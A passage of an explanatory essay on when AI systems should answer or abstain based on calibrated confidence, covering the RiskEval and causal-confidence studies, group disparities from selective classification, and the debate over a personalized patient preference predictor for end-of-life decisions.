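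The ten models kept answering nearly everything as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even when prompted to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should, since the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right.

Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence. The table gives results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, at penalties of 10 and above. The scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ.

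| Model | Average confidence | ECE | Score from the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.726 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The threshold improved all ten models' scores compared with their own decisions, so their confidence contained information that they had not used. But their confidence was so inflated that every score stayed below zero, the score for always abstaining. On easier science questions, the same rule gave nine of the ten models a positive average score across all penalties.

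*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reaches a more favorable conclusion. It first measured each model's confidence on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an extra option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did. It behaved as if it had a soft threshold, tending to abstain when its confidence was below about 77%.

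To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Adding a pattern typical of high confidence lowered its abstention rate to 7.0%, while adding the opposite pattern raised it to 66.5%. In a final test, the researchers told models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold, and the models abstained more often as the threshold rose.

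The models did not exactly follow the instruction to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time even when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the first version of the instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept one that worked. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

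The two claims are largely compatible, because a model can abstain more often when it is less confident without becoming more careful when the penalty for mistakes rises. RiskEval gave models the penalty and left them to work out the threshold, while the other study stated the threshold. That study's prompt for free abstention also included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, which may explain why GPT-4o abstained so much.

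In RiskEval, models rarely abstained even when they stated low confidence, and telling them directly to use that confidence made almost no difference. The studies partly disagree, but they tested different models and measured confidence differently, so it's hard to tell which difference matters most. Both results give developers reason to calculate the threshold outside the model and apply it to confidence that has been corrected against real outcomes.

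Both studies also used questions with factual answers. Neither tested whether a model asks a traveler about seats when it is unsure of their preference. Asking may be easier to teach because the traveler can answer.

### Who gets fewer or worse answers

One researcher, interviewed about the digital twins, wanted them to be "95% accurate, for everyone, not 99% for some and 89% for others". A single confidence threshold can make such differences worse.

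The following invented example uses the same costs as before. An assistant acts when its confidence is above 90% and asks otherwise. Its confidence is accurate for typical users but too high for atypical ones.

| | Typical users | Atypical users |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the assistant always acts | 90% | 60% |
| Share of guesses above the threshold | 80% | 30% |
| Accuracy of those guesses | 95% | 60% |
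| Average result with the threshold | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Average result if the assistant always asks | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The assistant asks atypical users more questions than typical ones, and when it does act for them, it is wrong far more often. The threshold helps typical users but leaves atypical ones much worse off than if the assistant always asked.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, let models abstain on their least confident predictions in five sets of photos, X-rays and texts. Abstaining always raised average accuracy, but it could also widen the gaps between groups. When a model judging how pairs of sentences relate abstained on half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. When a model classified hair color in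 photos, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more.

A confidence threshold won't remove a model's mistakes about a group if the model is confidently relying on a shortcut that fails for that group. Many patients with fluid around a lung have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and will then be confidently wrong about untreated patients. Similarly, an assistant that has learned that parents want the shortest flight could be confidently wrong about a parent who prefers a long layover. When Jones and colleagues used a training method that made accuracy similar across groups before any abstaining, abstaining helped every group. But the method requires a group label for each training example.

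*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines how a system's abstentions affect the people being assessed. In its hypothetical example, a lender withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers. If the model has less data on some groups, their applications go to manual review more often and take longer. The paper argues that this could be unlawful discrimination in the UK even though the threshold is the same for everyone. It favors showing every prediction and flagging the uncertain ones, but it reports no experiment and leaves open whether such warnings improve decisions.

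An assistant could do something similar by showing its guess and asking for confirmation. Calibrating confidence within each group would help more with wrong bookings, because an assistant with accurate confidence acts only when acting is at least as good as asking. It wouldn't equalize the number of questions, since users who are harder to predict would still be asked more.

### When the patient can no longer answer

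These decisions are harder when the person cannot be asked. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. In studies, relatives who decide for a patient (surrogates) predict the patient's wishes only slightly better than chance.

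An earlier proposal would have used surveys of similar people to estimate the wishes of a patient who can't decide for herself. The personalized predictor, or P4, would instead be a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own material, such as medical records, emails and answers to health questionnaires. It would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how certain she would be. Her certainty is different from the model's confidence, since the model could be 95% confident that she would be torn between two treatments.

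Holding back is no longer a neutral option either, because continuing treatment may also go against her wishes. Suppose wrongly stopping treatment costs s and wrongly continuing it costs t. Based on these costs alone, doctors should stop only if:

P(patient would refuse treatment) > s / (s + t)

If wrongly stopping is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing, the threshold for stopping is 90%. People will disagree about that ratio, but doctors need a probability they can trust whichever ratio they use.

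Critics doubt that a P4 would be accurate enough. Some point out that language models give inconsistent answers when the wording changes. Starke and Jox warn that even a fine-tuned model could fall back on the majority views in its original training data. Others object to the 2024 proposal's claim that a P4 need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates. They argue that this leaves out the costs of building it, and that a tool for questioning relatives or settling disputes between them should be clearly better than they are.

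Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that the technical problems call for experiments and are no reason to give up. They cite a first prototype, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which Starke and Jox helped to build. The prototype used data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants and was up to 70.6% accurate, which matches or exceeds typical estimates for surrogates. It used machine-learning methods other than a fine-tuned language model. Earp and colleagues add that even a P4 no better than surrogates could ease the burden on relatives and help patients who have none. They would use it alongside human judgment, and they concede that the case for it is strongest if it is much more accurate.

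Their other main figure, "something like 85% accuracy" for a P4, is weaker than it looks. They suggest that a P4 this accurate would be much better than most surrogates, based on a study in which language models imitated 1,052 people after long interviews. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers after two weeks, so if people repeated 80% of their answers, the models would have matched 68%. The interviews were also not mainly about medical treatment.

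The debate over the personalized patient preference predictor (P4) is mostly about average accuracy, which doesn't settle what to do for one patient. A predictor with 70% confidence in every prediction would never reach a 90% threshold, so a useful P4 would have to identify which patients it can predict well.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) would hide whether its answer rests on the patient's own statements. If her messages contain a clear statement about life support, relatives and doctors should read it directly, with its date and context. If they contain nothing relevant, the P4 will still infer an answer from patterns in the general population and present it as hers. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find the patient's own statements and quote them word for word.

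This is a strong argument against a P4 that gives only an answer, but a weaker one against a P4 that reports low confidence when it lacks evidence, if that can be achieved. Many weak clues together may also support a conclusion that no single quotation does. Relatives would still have to interpret the quotations, and the P4 is meant to solve the problem with relatives' predictions. But they can check a quotation, whereas they would have to take a figure such as 85% on trust.

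Nobody can check that figure with the patient. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that she may have left no record of her wishes, cannot confirm the prediction now, and may die without regaining capacity. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. They would instead test predictions on healthy people who answer questions about imagined situations and, where possible, on people shortly before they lose capacity.

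Such tests can measure calibration for people who can still answer. Applying the result to incapacitated patients assumes that the model's errors are similar in both groups, which is doubtful if the incapacitated patients are older, sicker or have left fewer records. In addition, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. If each change reversed a yes-or-no answer, a prediction with a 90% chance of matching the old answer would have only a 66% chance of matching the new one (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

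There is also disagreement about what counts as a correct prediction. Earp and colleagues want a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) to sometimes follow a patient's deeper values rather than predict the choice she would actually make. For example, if a morbid fear of needles would have led her to refuse an infusion that her deeper values favored, they would want the P4 to predict that she would accept it. But if a healthy volunteer with the same fear refused the infusion in a test, the test would count the intended prediction as wrong.
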